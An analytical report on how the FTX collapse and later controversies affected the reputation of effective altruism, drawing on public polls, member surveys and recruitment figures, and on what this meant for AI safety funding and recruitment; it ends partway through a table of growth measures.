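# The reputation of effective altruism after 2022 and its effect on recruitment and AI safety

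## Effective altruism, AI safety and the collapse of FTX

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, and a loose set of organisations, whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others as much as they can with their money and time. It goes back to a 1972 argument by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Most people agree that it is right to ruin one's clothes to save a drowning child. Singer argued that distance should make no difference, so comfortable people should also give up much more than clothes to save lives abroad.

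The movement's founders added measurement to this. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance in 2007 to start GiveWell, which researches how much good charities do with their money. In 2009, the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to donate at least a tenth of their income, according to an October 2026 AFP explainer in The Standard. The movement took the name "effective altruism" in 2011.

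Most of the movement's work addresses global poverty, the suffering of animals on factory farms, and global catastrophic risks such as engineered pandemics and advanced AI. Effective altruists choose these causes by comparing problems on common criteria. Coefficient Giving (2025), the largest funder of the movement's work, uses importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how badly), neglectedness (how little money it already attracts) and tractability (how much additional money could achieve). Lead poisoning scored well on all three. It accounts for around a million deaths a year, and philanthropists had been spending only $10–15 million a year on it. AI safety also looks neglected, since the funder estimates that philanthropists spent about twenty times as much on climate change in 2023 as on AI safety in 2024.

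Many effective altruists accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. To a longtermist, an existential risk (one of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) can matter more than almost any present problem because it could affect so many future people. Richard Chappell, a philosopher who supports effective altruism, told AFP that catastrophic risk is the movement's most controversial cause.

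The movement is small and has no leader. The Economist estimated in *The “effective altruism” movement is louder than it is large* that it had probably never had more than 10,000 active members. It relies on a handful of organisations. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which MacAskill and Ord founded in 2012, runs the EA Global conferences and supports the wider community. 80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in a working life, advises people on careers that do good. Giving What We Can manages the giving pledge. Most of the money comes through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). For most of its history its staff worked mainly for that couple,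 and it says in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that it changed its name mainly to signal that it now advises many donors.

### How AI safety came to lean on the movement

AI safety is research and policy work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. The worry is older than effective altruism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing drew together the online "rationalist" community, has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed the same danger as an existential risk. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the technical field to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned these concerns into five research problems. They included reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable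 oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. *Mind the Gap!* also describes effective altruism as heavily influencing the field's direction.

Much of that influence was financial. Tuna and Moskovitz gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, about ten years ago, and $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017. Moskovitz then invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round of 2021, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, which attributes the couple's early interest in AI to their embrace of effective altruism. Coefficient Giving's claim that it "jumpstarted" the field from 2015 is self-praise, but the funding figures make it believable. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, Benjamin Todd estimated that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic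 money for AI safety, and often 80 per cent of a single organisation's budget. His estimate excludes government and company spending. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving called its share and that of Good Ventures "concentrated". Both texts are appeals to other donors, who have more reason to give if the field depends on one funder, so the exact shares deserve some caution.

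The movement also gave people routes into AI safety work. 80,000 Hours steered readers towards jobs in the field, and Open Philanthropy paid for scholarships and career-transition grants. Open Philanthropy also supported MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and BlueDot Impact, whose online courses have trained over 4,500 people. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of how the community formed, identifies career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions as the ways its ideas spread.

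Effective altruism also gave people interested in AI safety places to meet. Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and MacAskill were among the speakers at the 2015 EA Global conference in Mountain View, California. More recently, 80,000 Hours, in *AI safety fieldbuilding*, has pointed newcomers to university groups and to shared offices such as Constellation and LISA. A young researcher could discover AI safety through one of the movement's websites, meet collaborators at its conferences and live on one of its grants.

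Effective altruism and AI safety are still distinct. Zachary Robinson, who heads CEA, told AFP in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that it would be false to say effective altruism is AI safety, and that global health has for years received much more of the money. Robinson has an obvious interest in saying so, but Forbes India also found that global health had received the largest share of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving. AI safety also has origins outside effective altruism. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces AI safety and the neighbouring field of AI ethics to the ethics of technology, social studies of science and the engineering of safe industrial systems, and finds that AI safety has since expanded to include technical governance and system safety.

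The effect of the movement's reputation on AI safety is harder to judge because the boundary between the two is blurred. Many AI safety researchers came through machine-learning departments or company laboratories and never belonged to the movement, while others belonged and drifted away. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the movement's own forum, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says he is not an effective altruist, though Karnofsky is his brother-in-law and many observers count Amodei among the movement's early figures.

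### 2022 before the collapse

By 2021 the movement appeared to be rich. 80,000 Hours estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to it, but this was largely the paper value of a few founders' fortunes. Almost half was Moskovitz's, and over a third belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he had founded. Together these shares made up roughly four fifths of the total, and the FTX share depended on a company about two years old.

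Bankman-Fried was the movement's best-known example of "earning to give", which means choosing a lucrative career in order to donate most of the proceeds. In February 2022 his foundation launched a fund for projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In its launch announcement, the FTX Future Fund (2022) described his career as earning to give and planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. Its interests included the safe development of AI and effective altruism itself. It wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and it treated 2022 as a test of ways to give money away quickly. Its first open call closed on 21 March and drew about 1,700 applications.

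Spending on recruitment rose as more money went into growing the movement. Funders paid for student organisers, retreats and travel to conferences, and 80,000 Hours ranked building effective altruism among its highest-priority problems. Members were already arguing over whether the spending looked wasteful and self-serving.

The publicity peaked in August, when MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, which argues for longtermism to general readers. The New York Times, the New Yorker, the Guardian, the BBC and TIME all ran pieces by or about him. In *Selling "longtermism"* (2022), a hostile commentary for Salon, Émile Torres called this a "media blitz" and accused MacAskill of leaving out the stranger parts of the doctrine, such as vast future populations of digital people, because they would put readers off. Torres attributes motives more freely than the quotations warrant. But the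 piece is useful because it appeared in September 2022, two months before FTX failed, and so shows that some of the hostility seen after the collapse already existed. A fair estimate of the damage FTX caused has to exclude that earlier hostility.

MacAskill also sat on the Future Fund's team, helping to give away Bankman-Fried's money. He was a philosopher who had co-founded the movement's main organisations, and he was its public face that summer.

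### The collapse

On 2 November 2022, the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, held a large quantity of a token that FTX itself had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, exposing a shortfall of about $8 billion in the exchange's accounts. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November and said in an open letter that they were "devastated" that many committed grants would probably go unpaid (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

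A jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and on 28 March 2024 a federal court in Manhattan sentenced him to 25 years in prison, as DW's *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years over FTX fraud* (2024) reported. The court also ordered him to forfeit more than $11 billion. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison* (2024), he told customers that FTX kept their deposits safe and separate from the company's own assets, while he had colleagues alter the exchange's code so that Alameda could withdraw practically unlimited sums. He used the money for investments, property and political donations, and to repay Alameda's loans. These details were very damaging for a movement that had held him up as proof that one could get rich in order to do good.

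The Future Fund had by then made about $100 million in grants, according to *Future Fund*, an entry on the movement's forum. By one estimate based on its grants database, about $32 million of this went to AI safety between February and August 2022. Applicants who had been promised grants but not yet paid received nothing. Some who had been paid in the last months before the bankruptcy had to return the money, because the bankruptcy process covered payments made from August onwards.

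In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email in which he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. In February TIME published women's accounts of sexual harassment and abuse in effective altruist circles, and in March it reported that some of the movement's leaders had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried years earlier.

### Money, trust and standing

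When FTX failed, the effective altruism movement lost money, the trust of its own members and its standing with outsiders, all within a few weeks. These losses were separate. Even an honest failure would have ended the funding and shrunk the projects that depended on it, but nobody would have thought worse of effective altruism. Members who lost trust in the movement's leaders, concluding that they had been careless about whom they praised, could still go on giving a tenth of their income to malaria charities. The movement also lost standing among people who had no stake in it, some of whom first heard of it in a story about fraud.

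The usual evidence, such as the number of applications, does not distinguish between these causes. If fewer students applied to a conference in 2023, the organisers may have had less to spend on advertising and travel, members may have stopped urging their friends to come, or the students may have read about Bankman-Fried and stayed away. Recruitment into AI safety is even harder to interpret because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after the bankruptcy filing, and public interest in AI jumped. Recruitment could have held steady after that date even if the collapse damaged it, with excitement over AI offsetting the loss.

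*Awareness* is the share of a population that has heard of effective altruism. Measuring it requires a stated test of real familiarity, because survey respondents will claim to know things they have never heard of. *Sentiment* is how favourably or unfavourably those who are aware see the movement. Torres noted that writers inside the movement drew much the same distinction before 2022, reasoning that people join a movement only if they know of it and like what they know. A scandal can raise awareness while worsening sentiment, but low awareness limits the harm. If one adult in fifty knew of the movement and half of those disliked it, only one in a hundred would be hostile.

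*Spillover* is harm to the reputation of people or groups who took no part in a scandal but have some association with those who did. Here it would have to spread from FTX to effective altruism and then from effective altruism to AI safety, and each step needs its own evidence. A malaria researcher with a grant from Open Philanthropy and an AI safety researcher who had never been to an EA Global conference were both exposed to it, the first through the grant and the second through the field's association with effective altruism.

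*Backlash* means organised or widespread hostility in response to a movement's conduct, growth or influence. Poor sentiment alone is not backlash, since many people dislike a movement without acting on it. Backlash can also arise without fraud. In the autumn of 2026, members of the Trump administration turned on effective altruism. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea* (2026), an Economist leader reprinted by Hindustan Times, took the attacks as a sign of the movement's influence, arguing that the administration feared the movement would succeed in throttling AI.

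## What surveys of the public, students and members found

How far the damage reached outsiders depends first on how many of them had heard of effective altruism, and poll estimates of that number differ by a factor of roughly twenty. In October 2023, as Bankman-Fried's trial began, 22 per cent of the 1,000 US adult citizens polled by YouGov (2023) said they were familiar with effective altruism. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement's network, runs most of the other polls. Its survey in the same week estimated that about 3 per cent of Americans had really heard of the movement, or about 1 per cent on a stricter test.

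### How many Americans know the movement

The gap arose because YouGov accepted a yes from respondents, while Rethink Priorities went on to check for over-claiming. *How many people have heard of effective altruism*, Rethink Priorities' account of its polling before the collapse, attributes over-claiming mostly to respondents not wanting to look ignorant. Respondents rarely lie outright, but they tick the box when a phrase sounds familiar and they aren't sure. This mistake is easy to make with "effective altruism" because it joins two ordinary words that most people can understand without having heard of the movement.

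To gauge how often people claim to have heard of terms they haven't, Rethink Priorities included a made-up one, "globally neutral advocacy", in its list. Among Americans, 8 per cent claimed to have heard of it, compared with 5 per cent for longtermism.

In Pulse, the organisation's large recurring survey of US adults, respondents first pick out the terms they have heard of. Those who pick effective altruism then say whether they have at least a basic understanding of it, and if they say yes, they explain it in their own words. Researchers grade the explanations using two tests. An explanation passes the "permissive" test if it alludes to some of the core ideas. To pass the "stringent" test, it has to refer unambiguously to a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or to a person associated with the movement, such as Bankman-Fried. Definitions copied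 from a website fail.

In each round of polling, these checks removed most of the people who had claimed to know the term:

| Fieldwork | Claimed to have heard of it | Passed the looser check | Passed the stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | about 3% | about 1% |
| July–September 2024 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |
| February–April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | 1% or less |

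The first round had 6,130 respondents, the 2024 wave of Pulse 4,890 and the 2025 wave about 5,600. The upper figure for May 2022 comes from *YouGov Poll on SBF and EA*, a discussion on the movement's forum, where a participant cited it as a reason to distrust YouGov's 22 per cent. Rethink Priorities suspected that even its own 2.6 per cent was somewhat inflated.

The table does not establish that awareness declined. The pollster regards the rounds as broadly consistent, and small changes are hard to detect when so few people know the term. The October 2023 estimate of 3 per cent, for example, had a range of 1.7 to 4.4 per cent. But the table is strong evidence against the big jump in awareness that one might expect after a year of headlines about FTX.

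YouGov's own numbers also suggest that claimed familiarity is a poor measure of awareness. For *Cryptocurrency, Charity, and Wealth* (2022), YouGov asked 1,000 citizens the same question on 18–21 November 2022, a week after the bankruptcy filing, and 28 per cent said they were familiar with effective altruism. Eleven months later the figure was 22 per cent. A fifth of the people who knew about the movement are unlikely to have forgotten it in the year newspapers wrote about it most. A change in how readily people say yes is a more plausible explanation for the drop.

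Awareness of the movement varies widely among Americans. In the 2025 wave, Rethink Priorities found that men were two to three times as likely as women to pass the test. Awareness peaked between the ages of 25 and 45 and rose with income and education. People who had attended a selected group of "elite" universities knew more about the movement than those who had attended other universities, and the pollster's separate work at elite American universities suggests that average awareness there could exceed 10 per cent. These are the people effective altruists have tried hardest to recruit, so a national figure of 1 or 2 per cent understates awareness among them.

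Its organisations and leading figures are obscure too. In 2025, 6 per cent of US adults claimed to have heard of GiveWell, 4 per cent of Open Philanthropy, under 3 per cent of Giving What We Can and about 1 per cent of 80,000 Hours, compared with 63 per cent for Doctors Without Borders. Respondents claimed to have heard of MacAskill and Bostrom about as often as a person the researchers had invented. Bostrom's email, which upset many members in January 2023, is therefore very unlikely to have had any measurable effect on national opinion.

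More adults said they recognised the names Bankman-Fried (20 per cent) and FTX (16 per cent) than effective altruism (12 per cent). Most Americans who remembered the fraud therefore could not have explained the philosophy behind his giving. Recognition of Bankman-Fried and FTX had fallen by two or three percentage points since the previous summer.

### What people who know it think of it

YouGov found that most people approved of effective altruism when it described the movement as a philosophy of using evidence and reasoning to do the most good possible with given resources. In November 2022, 61 per cent approved, 15 per cent disapproved and the rest weren't sure. In October 2023, 67 per cent approved, as did 81 per cent of those who said they already knew of the movement.

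The 81 per cent approval figure is very weak evidence of what people who know effective altruism think of it. Suppose 22 people in 100 claim to know it but only three do, and the other nineteen are reacting to a pleasant sentence they have just read. If about 94 per cent of those nineteen approved, overall approval would be 81 per cent even if all three informed people disapproved. That is improbable, but the poll cannot exclude it. YouGov measured how many Americans object to doing good efficiently, and few do, even when they have just answered questions about Bankman-Fried and crypto scams.

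YouGov's write-up of the 2023 poll probably swaps Bankman-Fried's favourable and unfavourable ratings. It gives them as 37 per cent favourable and 13 per cent unfavourable, but describes opinion of him as having worsened since November 2022, when the ratings were 16 per cent favourable and 26 per cent unfavourable.

Rethink Priorities asked for opinions only from people who had passed its awareness tests, which comes far closer to measuring sentiment as defined earlier. In the 2025 wave, 65 to 70 per cent of them felt at least slightly positive towards effective altruism and 20 to 28 per cent felt negative, depending on which test they had passed. Multiplying the negative shares by the 1 to 2 per cent of adults who are aware of effective altruism gives the share of the country's adults who know of it and feel negative towards it, which is between one in 500 (20 per cent of 1 per cent) and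 about one in 180 (28 per cent of 2 per cent).

These percentages are based on very few people. One per cent of 5,600 respondents is 56, and with 56 answers a finding of 65 per cent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 points. The pollster weights its sample to match the population, so the actual number of informed respondents will differ somewhat. In the previous wave, in 2024, 51 per cent of those who passed the stricter test were positive and 38 per cent negative. Nine respondents alluded to FTX when explaining what effective altruism was, and all nine were negative. They gave more than half of the negative answers, so there were fewer than eighteen such answers in total. The apparent improvement between 2024 and 2025 could be due to a few people's answers, and Rethink Priorities does not treat it as reliable.

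A mention of Bankman-Fried is enough to pass the stricter test, so the best-informed group includes people who know effective altruism only as the fraudster's philosophy. This lowers the group's sentiment, so the 2024 figures do not show that people like the movement less the more they learn about it.

In every comparison so far, people who had heard of FTX thought worse of the movement than people who hadn't. In 2025, among respondents who passed the stricter test, the average rating was 4.4 for those who had heard of FTX and 5.6 for those who hadn't. With the looser test, the figures were 4.5 and 5.5. Differences this large would seldom arise by chance (p = 0.008 and p = 0.01, respectively), but they could exist even if FTX changed nobody's mind. People who follow financial scandals may differ in other ways from people who don't, and may be more skeptical of claims about doing good.

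An earlier estimate of the same difference was larger. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, from mid-2023, compiles polls of the general public before and after the collapse and of more educated and better-informed Americans in February and March 2023. About 99 per cent of the people who knew of effective altruism did not mention FTX. Their attitudes were positive overall and may have improved. But attitudes were lower among those who also knew about FTX (d = −1.5, "with large uncertainty").

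The letter d stands for Cohen's d, a standard way of expressing the distance between two groups:

d = (average rating among people who knew of both − average rating among people who knew only of effective altruism) ÷ standard deviation of ratings within the groups

A value of −1.5 is very large for opinion research. If ratings in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the average person who knew of both liked the movement less than about 93 per cent of the people who knew only of the movement did.

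The uncertainty comes from the small number of people who knew of both. If, to use made-up numbers, ten respondents knew of both and another hundred knew only of effective altruism, the 95 per cent interval around −1.5 would run from about −2.2 to −0.8. Even −0.8 is a large effect, so the direction of the finding is more trustworthy than its size. The 2025 results suggest a smaller gap. A difference of 1.2 points equals 1.5 standard deviations only if ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and opinions that are two-thirds positive and about a quarter negative probably vary more than that.

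Average opinion of effective altruism could look flat even if opinion fell sharply among people who know of both the movement and FTX. If one person in twenty who knows the movement also knows about FTX, and rates the movement 1.5 standard deviations lower as a result, the average among everyone who knows the movement falls by only 0.075 of a standard deviation. A poll with a few dozen informed respondents could not detect a drop that small. The compilation cautions that opinion may well have worsened among people highly familiar with both.

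Rethink Priorities also described effective altruism to people who had never heard of it. The description said that effective altruists use reasoning and evidence to find the best ways of doing good, and that they mostly support work on global poverty, factory farming and long-term risks such as AI. In early 2025, 57 per cent responded positively, 36 per cent were neutral and 7 per cent were negative. This was slightly worse than in 2024, and the decline was largest among Republicans, older people and those with less formal education. Positive responses fell from 59 to 50 per cent among Republicans and from 73 to 67 per cent among Democrats. FTX is unlikely to have caused the decline, since these respondents had not heard of the movement and the exchange had failed more than two years earlier. Republicans were already less positive than Democrats well before the Trump administration's attacks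 of 2026.

### Students, and the thirteen who mentioned FTX

University students matter more to effective altruism than the average adult does, because student groups have supplied many of its recruits. Between November 2022 and February 2023, Rethink Priorities surveyed American university students on their awareness of the movement, and the mid-2023 compilation used the results to argue that FTX had barely registered with them. Interviewers asked students what they thought effective altruism meant, and where and when they had first heard of it. Thirteen who had encountered the movement mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried, directly or indirectly, which the compilation reports as 1.1 per cent of all respondents.

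Most of the students surveyed had never encountered effective altruism, so they had no opinion of it for FTX to damage. The relevant group for a question about reputation is therefore the 233 who had encountered it. Thirteen of them, or 5.6 per cent, connected the movement with FTX. The lower percentage, which counts the same thirteen out of all the students surveyed, is a fair measure of how common that connection is on campus.

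The number of mentions has also been corrected, from 18 to 13. After a reader commented that 18 was 7.7 per cent of the students who had heard of the movement, the compilation's author found that only 13 of the 18 students who mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried had encountered effective altruism. The total sample size is uncertain, because the figure of 1.1 per cent of all students could be based on either number. If it is based on 13, there were about 1,180 students, and roughly a fifth had encountered the movement. If it is based on 18, there were about 1,640, and the share was about a seventh.

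Even 5.6 per cent is best understood as a minimum. A student who heard about effective altruism from a roommate in 2021, then came to dislike it after reading about the fraud, would answer "from my roommate" and not be counted. The reader who questioned the percentage proposed asking whether people had any concerns or negative opinions about the movement, which would have been a much better test. The fieldwork also ended eight months before the trial put Bankman-Fried back in the news.

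CEA polled some of the organisers of university groups in May 2023. They were fairly relaxed about how their group was perceived on campus, rating their worry at 3.8 out of 10 on average. Two mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect, though one thought that might change in the autumn. Organisers are well placed to notice awkward questions at a freshers' fair, but they can't easily tell if other students are staying away from their table.

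The low rate of mentions may also explain why organisers' anecdotes sound worse than the survey results. An organiser who talks to thirty students who know of the movement, each with a 5.6 per cent chance of raising FTX, has about an 82 per cent chance of hearing about it at least once. Almost every organiser would therefore have had a story to tell, as the compilation also notes. It suggests, as a guess, that hostile reactions on campus had more to do with the movement's association with the technology industry and with earning to give than with FTX.

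### What members thought

In December 2022, a few weeks after FTX collapsed, Rethink Priorities worked with CEA to add questions about it to its annual survey of effective altruists. Of the survey's 3,567 respondents that year, 1,012 answered the FTX questions. Another 300 people answered them through a separate link, bringing the sample to 1,312, a substantial share of such a small movement.

Respondents rated their satisfaction with the community from 1 to 10, and also recalled how satisfied they had been at the start of November. The average had dropped by 0.54 points, to 6.99, and the median from 8 to 7. The mid-2023 compilation appears to give the level before the crisis, about 7.5, as the level after it. People who were angry in December may have misremembered how satisfied they were before the collapse. But the annual survey had opened before the collapse, so the researchers could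 also track ratings day by day, and those fell as the news came out. More committed members tend to answer early, which could have produced a false decline, but ratings fell at every level of engagement.

The pollster called the half-point fall in satisfaction significant but small. Several members disagreed, and one noted that such ratings nearly always fall between 7 and 9.5, since people who would give their community a 3 tend to leave it. The individual answers support the members. Among the 951 people who rated both periods, 43 per cent had become less satisfied, 53 per cent had not changed and 4 per cent had become more satisfied. Two-thirds of those whose ratings fell went down by a single point. If each unchanged rating counts as half, the chance that a member was more satisfied before than after is 69.3 per cent (42.7 plus half of 53.2), where 50 would mean no net change. This corresponds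 to a fall of about 0.7 standard deviations.

The crisis mainly damaged trust in people and institutions. Thirty-one per cent had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, not counting employees of FTX and Alameda. Fifty-eight per cent said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's central organisations, and 55 per cent about the community and its norms. Only 25 per cent said it had given them concerns about the movement's principles or philosophy, while 66 per cent said it had not. Most still trusted Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and CEA, though CEA was the least trusted of the three. More people thought the community had responded well so far (47 per cent) than badly (21 per cent).

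Respondents who gave higher priority to longtermist causes, a category in which the survey included AI risk, reported fewer concerns and more trust in Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. People who favoured global poverty and mental health were more worried on every question and more inclined to stop associating themselves with the movement. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that FTX hurt AI safety most because Bankman-Fried's foundation had funded it so heavily. Longtermists may have had a greater stake in the leadership and been slower to blame it.

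Committed members had fewer doubts about the principles than casual members did, but more doubts about the central organisations and their leaders. Because they knew these leaders better, their loss of confidence is harder to dismiss as a reaction to newspaper coverage.

*Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) reported that satisfaction was lower still a year later, averaging 6.77 in December 2023 and January 2024. Respondents' recalled ratings for the period shortly after the collapse were lower than the ratings members gave at the time, and the paper suggests that satisfaction may have reached its lowest point some time in 2023 and then partly recovered. One reader of the Rethink Priorities results calculated that only about 12 per cent of respondents gave a 9 or 10 and fewer than 40 per cent gave 8 or more.

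Dissatisfied members cited several other grievances more often than scandals such as FTX. Among those who gave reasons, 22 per cent cited the choice of causes as very important, 20 per cent leadership, 19 per cent justice, equity, inclusion and diversity, 18 per cent scandals, and 16 per cent too much focus on AI, existential risk and longtermism. The figure for scandals probably understates the part that FTX played, because somebody who blamed the leadership in January 2024 may well have been thinking of how it dealt with Bankman-Fried. The last reason shows that the tie between effective altruism and AI safety also lost the movement goodwill among its own members, separately from any harm the movement did to AI safety.

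The same survey found that 46 per cent wanted more change in response to FTX than had taken place, while 26 per cent did not. Rethink Priorities also found that 41 per cent saw a leadership vacuum, while 22 per cent did not. Trust in the three main organisations had fallen slightly further since December 2022, although the change for 80,000 Hours was too small to be sure of.

Members' actions matter more for recruitment than their feelings. Over the previous year, 39 per cent had become less engaged and 29 per cent more engaged. Thirty-one per cent had stopped referring to "EA" while continuing to promote its projects or ideas. A year earlier, in December 2022, a similar share, 38 per cent, had said that they were less likely to associate themselves publicly with the movement. Fifteen per cent had stopped promoting effective altruism temporarily and 6.3 per cent permanently. Only 4.3 per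 cent had stopped working on the movement's projects, and 2.5 per cent had stopped donating.

None of these figures covers people who left. Somebody who quit in disgust in early 2023 was unlikely to fill in a survey for effective altruists the following winter, and one Rethink Priorities reader argued that the most dissatisfied were probably missing from the counts of changed behaviour as well. If a tenth of the members had left and would have rated the community at 3, the average including them would have been about 6.4 instead of 6.77. There could also be a bias in the other direction, because angry people sometimes seek out a survey to complain. The December 2022 sample offers some reassurance about that, since about 80 per cent of the people offered the FTX questions answered them, close to the 83 per cent who had agreed to answer optional questions before the crisis.

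The surveys also cannot isolate FTX as the cause of the decline. A Rethink Priorities employee conceded that the design is not well suited to showing causation, but thought it fair to blame the crisis given everything else members had said about it. That seems right for December 2022, but the further decline to 6.77 is harder to attribute because 2023 also brought the reports of sexual harassment, Bostrom's apology, and arguments about AI that had nothing to do with fraud.

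### People the polls did not reach

One can argue from these results that outsiders barely noticed. Hardly any Americans know of the movement, most of those who do have a favorable view of it, and few students connected it with FTX. The mid-2023 compilation concluded that people outside effective altruism "mostly can't be bothered to pay attention", which describes the general public well up to early 2025.

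The opposing argument is that effective altruism depends on its reputation among a few thousand officials, journalists, donors, machine-learning researchers and ambitious graduates, not among the general public. These people decide whether effective altruists get meetings, favourable coverage, grants and recruits. They are more likely than average to have heard of both the movement and the FTX fraud, and people who know about both have much lower opinions of the movement. Nationally representative samples include almost none of them. A reader of the compilation asked whether anybody planned to survey the Bay Area technology scene, machine-learning researchers or academics at leading universities, and its author knew of no such plans. The authors had heard that people working in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX and found this plausible, though one suspected that effective altruists in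 policy overestimate how much outsiders care.

The second argument is more relevant to recruitment and AI safety, but the polls support it only indirectly, through the lower ratings among people who know of FTX. The best figures supporting it come from the members. A movement that spreads through friends, student groups and conferences depends on its members' willingness to talk about it. If nearly a third of them stop using its name, fewer newcomers will hear of it, even if they have no objection to it, and a poll of people outside the movement would not detect that loss.

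Rethink Priorities' position as pollster also deserves some suspicion. It works for the movement's organisations and funders, and it designed the questions for members with CEA, one of the bodies whose trustworthiness those questions measured. Yet its results do not appear skewed in the movement's favour. Its awareness tests found far less awareness of the movement than YouGov's did, and YouGov, which has no stake, published the more favourable approval ratings. Any bias is more likely to be in how results are described, such as a summary's use of "small" for a fall in satisfaction of 0.7 standard deviations.

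The public polls are also out of date. The last wave of Pulse closed in April 2025, and since the summer of 2026 the movement has had far more attention than FTX ever brought it. AFP's November report in Khaleej Times described effective altruism as once little known beyond technology, academia and politics, and now in the spotlight. The newest claim about public opinion comes from Peter Singer, a founding figure with an interest in defending the movement. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026) cites The Economist's October coverage for the claim that the movement "enjoys majority support" among people familiar with its tenets, but gives no percentage, sample or question. Majority support among informed people would not be new, since Rethink Priorities found 65 to 70 per cent in 2025. The people who have heard of effective altruism since then are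 a different population, and many of them will have heard of it first from its opponents.

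## What the growth figures show

People can lose faith in a movement's leaders and still attend its conferences, so the survey answers need checking against what people did. The movement's organisations track much of this behaviour along a *growth funnel*, the stages from first contact (a web visit) through regular contact (events, newsletters) to commitment (a pledge or a career).

Two people compiled such counts in the autumn of 2023 and reached very different conclusions. An anonymous writer on the movement's forum worked mostly from the public dashboards of CEA and EA Funds, which lets donors give to grant funds run by specialists. The writer saw a clear break in November 2022 and a lasting decline after it. A CEA employee collected figures from 14 organisations and projects for a meeting of the movement's leaders, and estimated that engagement at the early stages was still growing by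 about 30 per cent a year.

### Down the funnel in 2023

CEA's newsletter gained an average of 289 subscribers a month between June 2020 and early November 2022. The subscriber count fell in only one of those months, by four people. From December 2022 to September 2023, the newsletter lost an average of 153 subscribers a month.

Web traffic is harder to interpret. The homepage of effectivealtruism.org drew 10,000 to 20,000 views a month from 2017 to July 2022. Publicity for MacAskill's book raised that to about 50,000 in October, and in November, the month of the bankruptcy, it reached about 90,000. Many of the November visitors presumably came to find out about the fraud. Traffic to the site's introductory page is a better guide to interest in joining, and by the summer of 2023 it had fallen to its lowest level since 2017. However, that page had been losing readers since February 2022, before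 the book brought some back, and a technical fault spoiled the data for March to May 2022.

Google's lists of related searches give some idea of why people were looking up effective altruism. In the first three months of 2022, only one of the 19 top related searches was plainly negative ("effective altruism criticism"). In the summer of 2023, eight of the 19 were plainly negative, including "effective altruism cult", and four of those eight were directly about FTX. The lists rank phrases but don't show how many people searched for them, so we can't use them to estimate how many potential recruits turned away.

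The middle of the recruitment funnel stopped growing. The movement's forum had 143 per cent more logged-in users in October 2022 than a year earlier, but about the same number in August 2023 as in August 2022. CEA's online courses generally drew fewer people than in 2022. The London conference grew and the San Francisco one shrank, but attendance is weak evidence here because both had changed venue and CEA had less money to pay for travel. CEA also selects who attends, so the number of applications would be more informative. The forum writer asked for it but got no reply.

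Commitments fell furthest, with new pledges at Giving What We Can running about 70 per cent below their 2022 rate. The drop was larger in January 2023, at 80 per cent, perhaps because there was no new-year pledge drive, but it was still about 70 per cent when that month was excluded.

December 2022 was the first month since EA Funds opened in 2017 in which its number of donors did not exceed the figure for the same month a year earlier. Over the previous five years, December had brought 36 per cent more donors than November, but in 2022 it brought only 6 per cent more. The amount donated that December was 2.6 times the monthly average for the preceding three months, compared with 5.2 times in 2021 and 4.3 times in 2020. By September 2023, EA Funds had about 20 per cent fewer donors than a year before. Donations in the first nine months of 2023 were 23 per cent below those in the same period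 of 2022. The shortfall had been 35 per cent at the end of August, but two unusually large donations in September reduced it.

### Why the two analyses disagree

The CEA memo grouped its measures by stage and weighted them by the size of each programme and how much it revealed about the movement's growth. Its 2023 figures are projections from data collected in August:

| Measure | Change in 2022 | Projected change in 2023 |
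|---|---|---|
| Early-stage engagement | +73% | +30% |
| Middle-stage engagement | +53% | +68% |
| Late-stage engagement | +61% | +8% |
| Google searches for effective altruism | +186% | −21% |
| Google searches for existential risk from artificial general intelligence | +42% | +269% |
| New pledges, all giving organisations | +7% | −28% |
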